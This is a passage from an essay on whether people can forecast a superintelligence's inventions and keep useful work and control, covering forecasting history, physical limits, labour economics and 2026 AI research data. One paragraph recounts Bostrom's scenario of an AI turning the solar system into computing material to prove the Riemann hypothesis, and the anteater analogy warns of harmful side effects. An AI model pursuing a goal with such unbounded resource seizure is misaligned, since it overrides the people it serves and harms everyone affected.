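2. People cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how their scientific knowledge will grow.
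3. Therefore, people cannot predict the future course of history.

The argument depends on step 2, which Popper defended on the grounds that nobody can know today what they will only discover tomorrow. Suppose a chemist predicts that next year she will discover why a certain molecule kills malaria parasites. If she can already explain it, she has made the discovery this year; otherwise, she is only guessing that there is an explanation to find. Popper thought calculating machines had the same limit, since they couldn't output their future results without first computing them.

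This limits what people can predict about their own discoveries, but it doesn't stop a more capable mind from predicting what a less capable one will discover. A chemistry teacher usually knows what the class will find out in next week's experiment. A superintelligence might likewise know what human physicists were about to discover, even if they couldn't predict its next discovery.

Alasdair MacIntyre applied Popper's reasoning to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting that somebody will soon invent the wheel. When another person asks what a wheel is, the first describes its parts and how they fit together. That description already invents the wheel, so nobody else can invent it later. MacIntyre concluded that predicting a radically new concept makes no sense, since the predictor would already need to have the concept.

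The wheel is a convenient example for MacIntyre because anyone who can describe one can more or less make one. Most inventions are harder to make than to describe. Physicists have been describing fusion power stations since the 1950s, and engineers are still trying to build one that can supply a city.

People can also predict what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. Someone in the Stone Age could have predicted an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them, without imagining an axle. An 11th-century household could have hoped for cooler summers indoors without imagining an air conditioner. In the 13th century Roger Bacon correctly wrote that people could build flying machines, but he wrongly expected them to fly by flapping artificial wings, driven by a mechanism that a seated person turned.

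Popper accepted that some predictions were possible. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by naimisha_forest, quotes his remark that social scientists can test theories by predicting "that certain developments will take place under certain conditions". Defenders of Marx, one of Popper's targets, reply that Marx described tendencies and never made unconditional predictions. Mises Wire mentions this objection but sets it aside. Conditional predictions are also useful for inventions. Nobody knows whether there is a cheap material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature, but engineers can already predict how it would improve power lines.

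Some inventions, however, do things that nobody had thought of wanting. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke listed expected inventions and discoveries, such as flying machines, submarines and robots, alongside unexpected ones, such as X-rays, photography and nuclear energy. People had long watched birds and wanted to fly, but they had no reason to expect a photograph of the bones in a living hand, because nobody knew that any kind of ray could pass through flesh. If a superintelligence discovered new physical effects, some of its inventions would probably surprise people in the same way.

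### Limits that apply to every inventor

People can also know what an invention will not do. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that no engine can turn all its heat into useful work. In modern terms, the largest fraction it can convert is 1 − *T*₁/*T*₂, where *T*₂ is the temperature of the heat source and *T*₁ that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 150°C and releases waste heat at 20°C can convert at most about 31% of the heat. Carnot had only steam engines to study and could not have described a jet engine, but his limit applies to jet engines too.

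Computers have a similar limit. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces some heat. To erase a bit, a computer sets it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. Two possible states of the memory become one, and the laws of thermodynamics allow this only if the surroundings become more disordered to make up for it. The smallest possible amount of heat is

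*k* × *T* × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 27°C, or 300 degrees above absolute zero, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, uses up to about 1,000 watts and can do roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ additions or multiplications of 16-bit numbers a second. Each operation takes about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, some 150 million times the minimum energy needed to erase a single bit. One operation erases many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, the chip would be using 150,000 times the minimum. A superintelligence could therefore make chips far more efficient than today's, but people already know the limit on this kind of improvement.

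Forecasting from a physical limit requires knowing exactly what the limit rules out. Landauer's limit, for example, applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could avoid it. In 1973 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed that such a computer could in principle do any calculation, by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. Nobody has built a practical computer that gains much from this, but a superintelligence might. Cooling a computer also lowers the limit, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

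### Working out what is possible before anyone can build it

*Exploratory engineering* means using known physics to work out what future devices could do, without being able to build them yet. The term comes from the American engineer Eric Drexler, but the practice is older. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations for a rocket that could reach space. A rocket's final speed *v*, ignoring gravity and air resistance, is

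*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₁/*m*₂)

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust gas, *m*₁ is the rocket's mass with fuel and *m*₂ its mass without. Reaching orbit takes the equivalent of about 9.4 kilometres per second once losses to gravity and air are included, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4. The full rocket must then weigh about 8.5 times as much as the empty one, so 88% of it has to be fuel. That is difficult to build but not absurd, and dropping empty fuel tanks on the way up makes it easier. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years later.

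A calculation like Tsiolkovsky's shows that at least this much is possible, but not when anyone will do it or whether somebody will find a better way. Tsiolkovsky didn't need to foresee the pumps, alloys and guidance systems of a real rocket, because he only had to show that nothing in known physics ruled one out.

Drexler used the same method for a much more ambitious idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and, with detailed calculations, in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed *molecular manufacturing*, in which tiny machines would build products by bringing reactive molecules together in exactly the right positions. Such factories could make very strong materials and extremely small computers.

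Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that such machines could not work. He said the "fingers" that moved the atoms would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit where a reaction happens, and the atoms they moved would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by joining smaller molecules in a set order. Smalley answered that the machinery of cells needs water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler's designs called for rigid machines that would work without water, and few chemists had experience with reactions carried out that way.

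In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's proposal for molecular factories. It found that people could do the calculations, but nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions the factories could carry out, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make, and it recommended experiments. Forty years after Drexler's first book, nobody has built such a factory.

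This shows how exploratory engineering can go wrong, though it doesn't refute Drexler, since the method doesn't predict when things will be built. Tsiolkovsky relied on mechanics tested for two centuries and on the measured energy of a common reaction, while Drexler needed long sequences of reactions that nobody had carried out. Smalley was wrong if he meant to deny that machines can build some things molecule by molecule, since ribosomes do. But ribosomes don't prove that machines could build nearly everything Drexler hoped for.

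### Will people eventually get everything that is possible?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *technological completion conjecture*, which is that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people or their successors will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Deutsch claimed that any change the laws of nature permit is achievable with the right knowledge, and Bostrom adds that somebody will get that knowledge. If he is right, a list of possible capabilities is also a list of future ones, although without dates or designs.

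The conjecture is plausible for capabilities that many people want and engineers can approach by gradual improvement. It is hard to test, because a capability that nobody has obtained may need more time, and a defender of the conjecture can always call that capability unimportant. A civilisation might also decide never to develop a capability, or settle for an alternative that makes it unnecessary.

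A more basic objection is that nobody can write the list, because physics is incomplete. Physicists don't have an accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, and they don't know what dark matter is. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the physics of his day to estimate the age of the Sun. He thought it got its heat from matter falling together under gravity, and concluded that it had almost certainly been shining on the Earth for less than 500 million years. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, and has been able to shine for that long because it gets its energy from nuclear fusion, which nobody knew about in 1862. Thomson had allowed for such an error by adding that there might be sources of energy unknown to science.

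His mistake was in the list of energy sources. He also relied on the law that energy is conserved, which is still part of physics. A limit that follows from a general law, such as Carnot's, is therefore more reliable than one that assumes people already know every relevant material or force. New physics also seldom makes a sound design impossible. Einstein's theories corrected Newton's, but Tsiolkovsky's rocket would work just as well under either. So new discoveries in physics are likely to show that more technologies are possible than people had thought.

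### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Limits and calculations say little about which of the possible inventions a particular AI will make. People can sometimes predict its results anyway. Chess ratings, for example, predict how well one player will do against another. If a player's rating is *D* points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

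1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A player with an Elo rating 400 points above the opponent's has an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 points raises it to 0.99. A spectator who knows only the ratings can confidently predict who will win a match without knowing what the next move will be. A spectator who could predict every move of the stronger player could play just as well.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after Vinge, who had found that he could not write realistic characters much more intelligent than himself. As an agent becomes more capable than the person watching it, its actions become harder to predict, but the outcome may become easier to predict if the person knows the agent's goal. For example, someone who asked a superintelligence for a cheaper battery could reasonably expect to get one, if chemistry allows it, without being able to guess what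 it would be made of.

Chess makes this look easier than it would be, because a chess player has one known goal and how they reach it doesn't matter to anyone away from the board. In Conitzer's example, the ants could have predicted that the humans would kill many anteaters, but not that they would farm them first. Predicting that an AI will reach its goal is much less reassuring when the side effects are large and unpredictable.

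### Things that experts said were impossible

The French philosopher Auguste Comte made perhaps the most famous mistaken claim about what people could never know. In his *Course of Positive Philosophy*, published between 1830 and 1842, he wrote that people could work out a star's distance and motion but would never learn its chemical composition, because only its light reached the Earth and nobody could collect a sample.

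By then Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight, without knowing what caused them. In 1859, two years after Comte's death, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element absorbs and emits its own colours of light, so scientists could use the lines to identify elements in the Sun. Astronomers soon found a line that matched no known element. It came from helium, which chemists didn't identify on Earth until 1895. Comte was right that only light reaches us from the stars, but he underestimated how much people could learn from it.

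Clarke divided mistakes like this into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future*. In a *failure of nerve*, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. Shortly before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a practical flying machine would need an undiscovered metal or force, but the Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. In a *failure of imagination*, vital facts are still unknown and the forecaster doesn't allow for them. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, five years before nuclear fission was discovered.

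By these definitions, Comte's mistake was mostly a failure of imagination, although some of the facts he needed were available. These examples can mislead, because people retell the stories of experts who wrongly said "never" and forget those who were right. For example, nobody has built a perpetual motion machine, and patent offices are sensible to reject applications for them.

### How well forecasters have done

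A fairer test would score every prediction a person made. Karnofsky attempted this in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He asked a research firm, Arb, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-20th century. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction rather than for correct predictions. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). The figures below are for predictions about events at least 30 years ahead.

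| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected much ground traffic to float a foot or two above the surface. Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong among the predictions that Arb judged most difficult, and some of his successes were safe predictions, such as that nobody would travel through time. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

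The software engineer Dan Luu thinks this is too generous. Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which Luu argues should count as misses. Counting them that way would put the three writers' results somewhere between the last two columns. Luu also objects that Arb marked as right some statements that could hardly have been wrong, such as a remark that something "may well" happen. Luu scored a different group of well-known futurists more strictly and gave Ray Kurzweil 7%, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%.

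A good score is hard to define. The economist Bryan Caplan has reported winning all 23 of his resolved bets, but he mostly bet against other people's wild claims, so his record is little evidence that he can foresee anything new. Luu found that the more accurate forecasters knew their subjects in detail. Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon, got about half of his 2004 predictions about software right, though most of them covered only the next five to ten years. Luu admits picking the successful forecasters from memory, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the futurists' scores.

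Arb's figures also suggest that it is easier to predict what technology will be able to do than how it will affect the economy or culture. The three writers were right 51% of the time when they predicted capabilities alone (110 right, 106 wrong), and 35% of the time when they predicted economic or cultural effects (61 right, 112 wrong). Each of the three did better on capabilities. Floating cars are an example of the difference, since engineers have built vehicles that hover, but most people have had no reason to buy one.

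People may also be better at predicting what an invention will do than what it will be called. Leech recalls often smirking at predictions from the 1950s, then realising that they had come true under different names. We would expect this if MacIntyre was right about concepts but wrong to think that his point about them rules out prediction.

### Being wrong about when

Scoring predictions as simply right or wrong treats very different mistakes alike. In 1949 Clarke predicted that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Two American landers had reached Mars by then, and several rovers have followed, so he was wrong mainly about the date. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate between languages in the early 2000s. Luu reasonably marked this as false in 2022, since such translation hardly worked by 2010, but phones can now do it. Comte's mistake was different, because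 he thought that no amount of time would help.

Predicting when a technology will arrive seems to be much harder than predicting whether it is possible, and it gets harder further into the future. Karnofsky cites two studies of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Volunteers rated about as many of the predictions for 2009 true as false, but they rated almost three times as many of those for 2019 false as true. Luu objects to how the second study pooled the ratings, and calculates from the same data that only 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019 were plainly true.

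Kurzweil usually assumed that exponential growth would continue, often from a generous starting figure. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the worldwide figure was about 0.3 years, and much of that came from poorer countries catching up. Over decades, a small error in a growth rate leads to a large error in the forecast. Something that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in 20 years, but if it doubles every three years, it grows only about a hundredfold in that time and takes 30 years to grow a thousandfold.

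Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis were wrong in the opposite direction. In mid-2025, 65 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, had a median estimate of April 2044 for when it would be settled, with a range from June 2030 to February 2075 (listed beside casens, 2021, *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?*). A separate Metaculus question with 21 forecasters gave December 2059. The proof came in November 2026, before the 65 forecasters' range began.

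Forecasts for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had moved earlier by then, but they were still much too late. Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the estimated date was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved to 2035 shortly before the announcement. Zvi adds that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but nowhere near as early as 2026. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day period, it answered 0.05%.

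Experts' forecasts were no better. In October, Terence Tao thought the problem needed something beyond current AI. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he guessed people and AI might solve it by 2050, while The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that he expected no solution before then. The proof came about five weeks after Tao's comments, though Alpöge himself had thought he had decades.

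A few people did expect it. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet Daniel Litt $200, at even odds, that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. He won. In July 2026 a user of the social network X wrote a story in which the hypothesis was proved on 21 November, the day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the actual proof. But in the same story Gödel's theorem is overturned the following February, so the date was probably luck.

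Nearly all of these mistakes were about timing, since many mathematicians expected somebody to prove the hypothesis eventually. Nobody could have described the chain of theta lifts in advance without finding much of the proof, as MacIntyre's argument implies. People had even imagined an AI proving the hypothesis. Understanding AI cites a scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an AI given this problem turns the whole solar system into computing material. Bostrom meant this as a warning about badly chosen goals, not a forecast of how much computing the proof would need.

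Within a week of the announcement, a prediction market's odds that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Zvi thought that 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. Traders had changed their minds mostly about AI, since the problem was no easier than before. Forecasts of what AI will invent, and when, depend heavily on how fast AI improves, which people have found especially hard to predict.

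## Whether people would still have useful work to do

The argument concludes that people would stop being relevant because they could neither contribute to the world nor direct it (premise 4). "Relevant" can mean that people do useful work, that they have a say in what happens, or that they matter morally, so their suffering is bad. Someone can be relevant in one sense but not another. A plough horse in 1900 did useful work but had no say in what happened. A retired person may do no paid work but still vote. A newborn baby does no work and makes no decisions, yet nearly everyone thinks it matters as much as an adult. So if AI took over all useful work, people would not automatically lose their say or matter less.

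People often work with technologies they don't understand. Anaesthetists put patients to sleep with drugs that nobody can fully explain. Few delivery drivers have studied Einstein's theories of relativity, but they rely on satellite navigation, which would go wrong by kilometres a day if it didn't account for relativity.

Understanding a technology doesn't protect anyone's job. Until the middle of the twentieth century, observatories, armies and companies employed people called "computers" to do calculations by hand. They understood arithmetic, but electronic machines took over the work because they were faster and cheaper. In the same way, an AI could put inventors out of work even if people could easily understand all its inventions.

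The threat to useful work therefore comes mainly from AI doing the work better or more cheaply. The half of premise 4 about contributing needs a different reason, such as that a superintelligence would be better than people at everything. Even that would not by itself leave people with nothing useful to do.

### Trading with something better at every job

The economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 why two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently. The same reasoning applies to a person and an AI. Suppose an AI that controls a robot can either design circuits or cook, and is better at both than a person.

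| | Designs per hour | Meals per hour | Designs given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI's owner wants five meals. If the AI spends an hour cooking them, the owner gets five meals and no designs. If it spends the hour designing instead, the owner can trade five of the ten designs to a person for five meals and keep the other five designs. The person cooks for two and a half hours and receives five designs, twice as many as they could have produced in that time. Both sides gain because the person gives up fewer designs to cook a meal than the AI would. Economists say that the person has a *comparative advantage* in cooking.

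Comparative advantage depends on the AI's time being scarce, and it guarantees only that people can earn something by trading. Suppose the owner can rent a second AI and robot for $2.50 an hour, and together they can cook two meals in 24 minutes, which costs $1. A person needs an hour to cook two meals, so the owner has no reason to pay a person more than $1 an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in cooking, since an hour of their design work would be worth only 25 cents, but they might not be able to live on $1 an hour.

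The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 as machines replaced them. A horse could still pull a cart, but the work was no longer worth the price of its feed. People are in a better position than horses because they can own shares in the machines that replace them, and governments can tax the owners and pay everyone an income. Income from shares or the government would keep people fed, but it would not make their work more useful.

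A wage of $1 might also buy more than it does today. If AI cut most goods to a tenth of their current price, $1 would buy as much of them as $10 does now. Land and electricity might not become cheaper, though, because data centres would need them too.

### Restrepo's forecast and its critics

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) considers a future in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He divides that work into *bottleneck* work, which the economy needs to keep growing without limit, and *supplementary* work, which it doesn't. He argues that as computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may remain entirely human because computing power may have more important uses. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated", because it may not be essential for future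 growth.

In Restrepo's model, wages approach the value of the computing power it would take to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. A simplified version with one kind of worker shows how these two results fit together. Total output is

*a* × (*C* + *q* × *L*)

where *C* is the amount of computing, *L* is the number of hours people work, *q* is the computing needed to replace one of those hours, and *a* is the output from each unit of computing. An hour of human work adds *a* × *q* to output, so that is the wage. If computers do nine times as much work as people, workers receive 10% of total income. If they do 999 times as much, workers receive 0.1%, but their hourly wage is the same as before. If everyone then stopped working, the economy would shrink by only 0.1%, which is the sense in which nobody would miss us.

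The wage could still fall if programmers found a way to reproduce human work with half the computing. Then *q* would halve, and so would the wage, unless computing had also become more valuable for other purposes.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that "humans will indeed be missed". It argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of having people verify what AI produces. People would therefore move into work such as setting AI's goals, checking its results and accepting liability for them.

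Checking is the weakest of these examples, because software did nearly all of it for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a superintelligence's inventions might be too hard for people to check. Accepting liability is a more secure role for people, because it depends on the law rather than on who is more capable. A court can fine or imprison an engineer who approves an unsafe bridge, but it isn't clear how it could punish an AI. However, a person who can't judge what they are signing for does little more than take the blame if it fails.

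Others think that physical work will last longer. Walking around a cluttered room has often been harder for machines than playing chess, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's equations and finds that workers' share of income could stay above zero even if computing power grew without limit. This result depends on people still doing some physical tasks. A superintelligence would probably invent better robots, so people may eventually lose that work too.

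Restrepo's model also assumes that people and AI can trade with each other. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the common comparison of people next to advanced AI with ants next to people. Some argue that even then AI would want to trade with people, because it would always have something better to do with its time. But people don't trade with ants, even though ants could do useful jobs in places too small for human hands, partly because nobody can tell an ant what the job is. A worker doesn't need to know the theory behind a machine but does need to understand the instructions. People can follow written instructions, and a superintelligence could presumably write clear ones, so people would be much easier to employ than ants.

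### Work that people want a person to do

The limit on wages doesn't apply when customers specifically want a human. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet people still watch grandmasters play each other and pay them for lessons. The Olympic 100 metres final would be just as interesting if a robot could run faster than any athlete. Some people will also prefer a human priest, nurse or singer, even if a machine does the job just as well by every other measure.

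This could provide work for as long as people have money to spend on it, but perhaps not for everyone. Millions of people play chess, but few make a living from it, because spectators mostly want to watch the best. Care, teaching and live performance are more promising, since one nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. Even so, people who had lost other work would compete for these jobs and push wages down.

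Customers' preferences could change too. A patient who insists on a human surgeon today might accept a robot if its patients were twice as likely to survive. The preference for humans is likely to last longest where people value human involvement for its own sake, as in sport or friendship, and to be weakest where they mainly want a result. Most people want a cure for cancer much more than they want a human to have found it, so this preference would do little to protect human work in medical research.

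### Research in fiction and in 2026

Incomprehensible inventions would threaten research more than other kinds of work, because a researcher's job is to understand things. In Chiang's story, which *Nature* published in June 2000, nobody has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years, and human scientists only interpret the work of metahumans. Chiang reprinted the story in a 2002 collection under a more hopeful title, "The Evolution of Human Science", according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*.

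Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, which is the second-highest level on a scale by the research group Epoch AI. At the level below, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work had reached at least that lower level, but none had reached the highest, at which AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution to use without human involvement.

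Outsiders have had trouble judging how much this speeds up research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic in October 2026. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence for METR's conclusions from the published report to avoid helping competitors. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

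OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished a task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may come from researchers handing over more suitable tasks. Success rates also differed by type of task, ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

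These agents are not yet as cheap as the AI cook. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agents per day. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $420 for an agent's working day, or roughly $50 an hour. This is rough because the $2,400 is a median and the 5.7 may be an average, and an agent may do much more or less in an hour than a person. But it is already far below the pay of researchers at such companies.

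OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer to one question was 40% of the people on their team. This suggests that many researchers now consider the agents more useful than a large share of their colleagues. It doesn't mean that agents could replace those people, because the researchers who stayed would still be directing the agents.

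People still supplied most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, researchers on the first and largest stage of training credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said their idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Infobae quotes a researcher who had "no confidence" that people would keep this lead for long.

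Human researchers at these companies are therefore in a better position than the scientists in Chiang's story. They choose the questions and supervise machines that still make many mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents remain weak at planning experiments and judging research, and that work that looks finished may need substantial correction. Two months is too short to establish a trend, but the change between the two models brings researchers closer to the position of Chiang's scientists.

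### What young mathematicians expect

Mathematics is already closer to the story, because AI has produced results that people have spent months interpreting. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and 9% said they had become more likely to stay. According to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, about 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a permanent academic post, and a similar share felt less motivated to do research.

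Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating the survey as scientific data. It spread through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also asked about plans, and people who feel less likely to stay may stay anyway. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, and well before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may have worsened since.

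The respondents rarely complained that they couldn't understand AI's mathematics, but many worried that an AI would solve their problem first. One had become afraid to describe unfinished work to colleagues, in case somebody gave the problem to an AI. Another compared $2,000 of AI use with a $40,000 postdoctoral post, and did not trust university administrators to choose the person. These fears about competition and funding would remain even if every AI proof came with a perfect explanation.

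### Interpreting results as a job

The survey also asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if their main creative task became "proof digestion", meaning all the work between checking a proof and the community deeply understanding it. That work includes giving talks, writing survey articles and contributing to textbooks, and is close to what Chiang's scientists do.

There is a good case that this is real work. A mathematician with 45 years' experience argues in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* that mathematics has always been about understanding why a proof works and extending it to new problems. His example is compressed sensing, which lets a hospital scanner build an image from far fewer measurements, so patients don't have to lie still for as long. Its inventors had to understand several areas of mathematics and ask the right question. Mint's *Zero-sum game?* quotes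 the mathematician Benjamin Collas, who considers shared knowledge the real product of mathematics and published theorems its "residue".

An AI-generated paper appeared that was important to one survey respondent's project, but the respondent could not make sense of even its main theorem, and none of its human authors could clarify it much. The project stalled for several weeks, and someone who could explain the paper would have been useful.

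But AI might explain machine-made mathematics better than people do. AI wrote much of the longest explanations of the Riemann proof, and several respondents already ask AI to explain papers instead of waiting for their supervisor. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team, expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians do, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. That work includes explaining results, so if he is right, people who explain machine-made mathematics for a living would soon face the same competition as people who prove theorems.

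A superintelligence could take over explaining mathematics, but if what matters is that some people understand it, people still have to learn it themselves. One respondent objected to reading finished proofs for a related reason, comparing being given a proof to crossing a solid bridge between two mountains without ever having touched the valley walls or learned why the bridge had to be there.

Even if people still have reasons to learn, they may not be paid to do it, just as people who go to the gym usually pay for it themselves. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* separates the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to their function, and notes that either could happen without the other. One survey respondent found it hard to imagine anyone funding proof digestion on a large scale, and suspected that the idea came mostly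 from people with permanent jobs. Another expected that even an AI able to answer any mathematical question would reduce people's understanding in the long run, because there would be less money for anyone to study.

Governments might still pay some citizens to understand the science that their hospitals, power stations and armies depend on, even if a machine understands it better. Some people would learn it without pay. One respondent, who had never cared much about being first, wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

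### Keeping up by changing people

Another proposal is that people could keep up with AI by improving their own minds. They might connect their brains to computers or use drugs or genetic technology to become more intelligent. They might also move to faster hardware through *emulation*, which means simulating a person's brain on a computer in enough detail that the simulation thinks as that person does.

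Existing brain implants mostly restore abilities that people have lost. In January 2024 the company Neuralink put its first implant into a person, a paralysed man who then used it to play computer chess by thought. In the same year, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that an implant had enabled a man who could no longer speak clearly to talk through a computer. It identified about 97% of his words correctly, at around 32 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. The implant greatly helps him, but it would give a healthy person no advantage over talking.

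A brain implant with a faster connection might not help much with understanding. A mathematician can read a page of a proof in a minute or two and then spend a week working out why it is true. An implant that delivered the page in a second would save only the minute or two of reading. To shorten the week of work, it would have to improve how the brain reasons or forms concepts, and nobody knows how to build one that does this.

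Drugs such as caffeine help tired people concentrate, but they don't turn an average student into a great physicist. Some companies offer to rank embryos by predicted intelligence, and choosing one based on that ranking might raise a child's expected IQ by a few points. The child would also need more than twenty years to grow up and train as a scientist, which is a long time given how fast AI is advancing.

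Emulation is much further away. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of how the cells behave. If emulation did work, a person running a thousand times faster could fit a century of study into about five weeks. That would help greatly with inventions that arrive too fast to absorb. It might not help with cognitive closure, for the same reason that Vinge doubted a faster dog would have human insights. An emulated worker would run on computers that somebody could use for AI instead, so the cost of computing would limit their wage too.

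A superintelligence might solve these technical problems by inventing better brain technology, but people would still have to want the result. In Chiang's story, metahuman children exchange thoughts through a digital link that human brains can't use. Their parents must either watch them become incomprehensible or cut them off from other metahumans, so almost no parents still choose the gene therapy that makes a child metahuman. The story's narrator hopes for a gradual treatment for adults, which would avoid this choice.

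Even a successful enhancement treatment would not answer the question about present-day people, because an enhanced person is no longer one of them. Notebooks, teachers and AI tutors are different because they leave the brain's basic abilities unchanged. But the line between a present-day person and an enhanced one is not sharp, and someone who crossed it slowly might not care where it was. Adults understand many things they couldn't have understood at age four, and they don't usually feel that they have become someone else.

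## Whether people could direct a world they do not understand

People who earn nothing and invent nothing could still decide what the machines around them are for. Contrary to premise 4, people direct things they don't understand every day. A patient chooses whether to have a knee replaced without knowing how the surgeon will do it. Shareholders who can't fly a plane can vote out an airline's directors. A health minister who studied law can set a target for cutting cancer deaths and leave the chemistry to others.

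In these cases one person chooses the goal and an expert works out how to reach it. The patient needs to know what each option would probably do to their pain, their walking and their risk of infection, but not how the new joint works. Relying on an expert this way need not mean losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-life chatbot use, likewise does not treat deference as a problem in itself or as a sign that an AI has disempowered someone.

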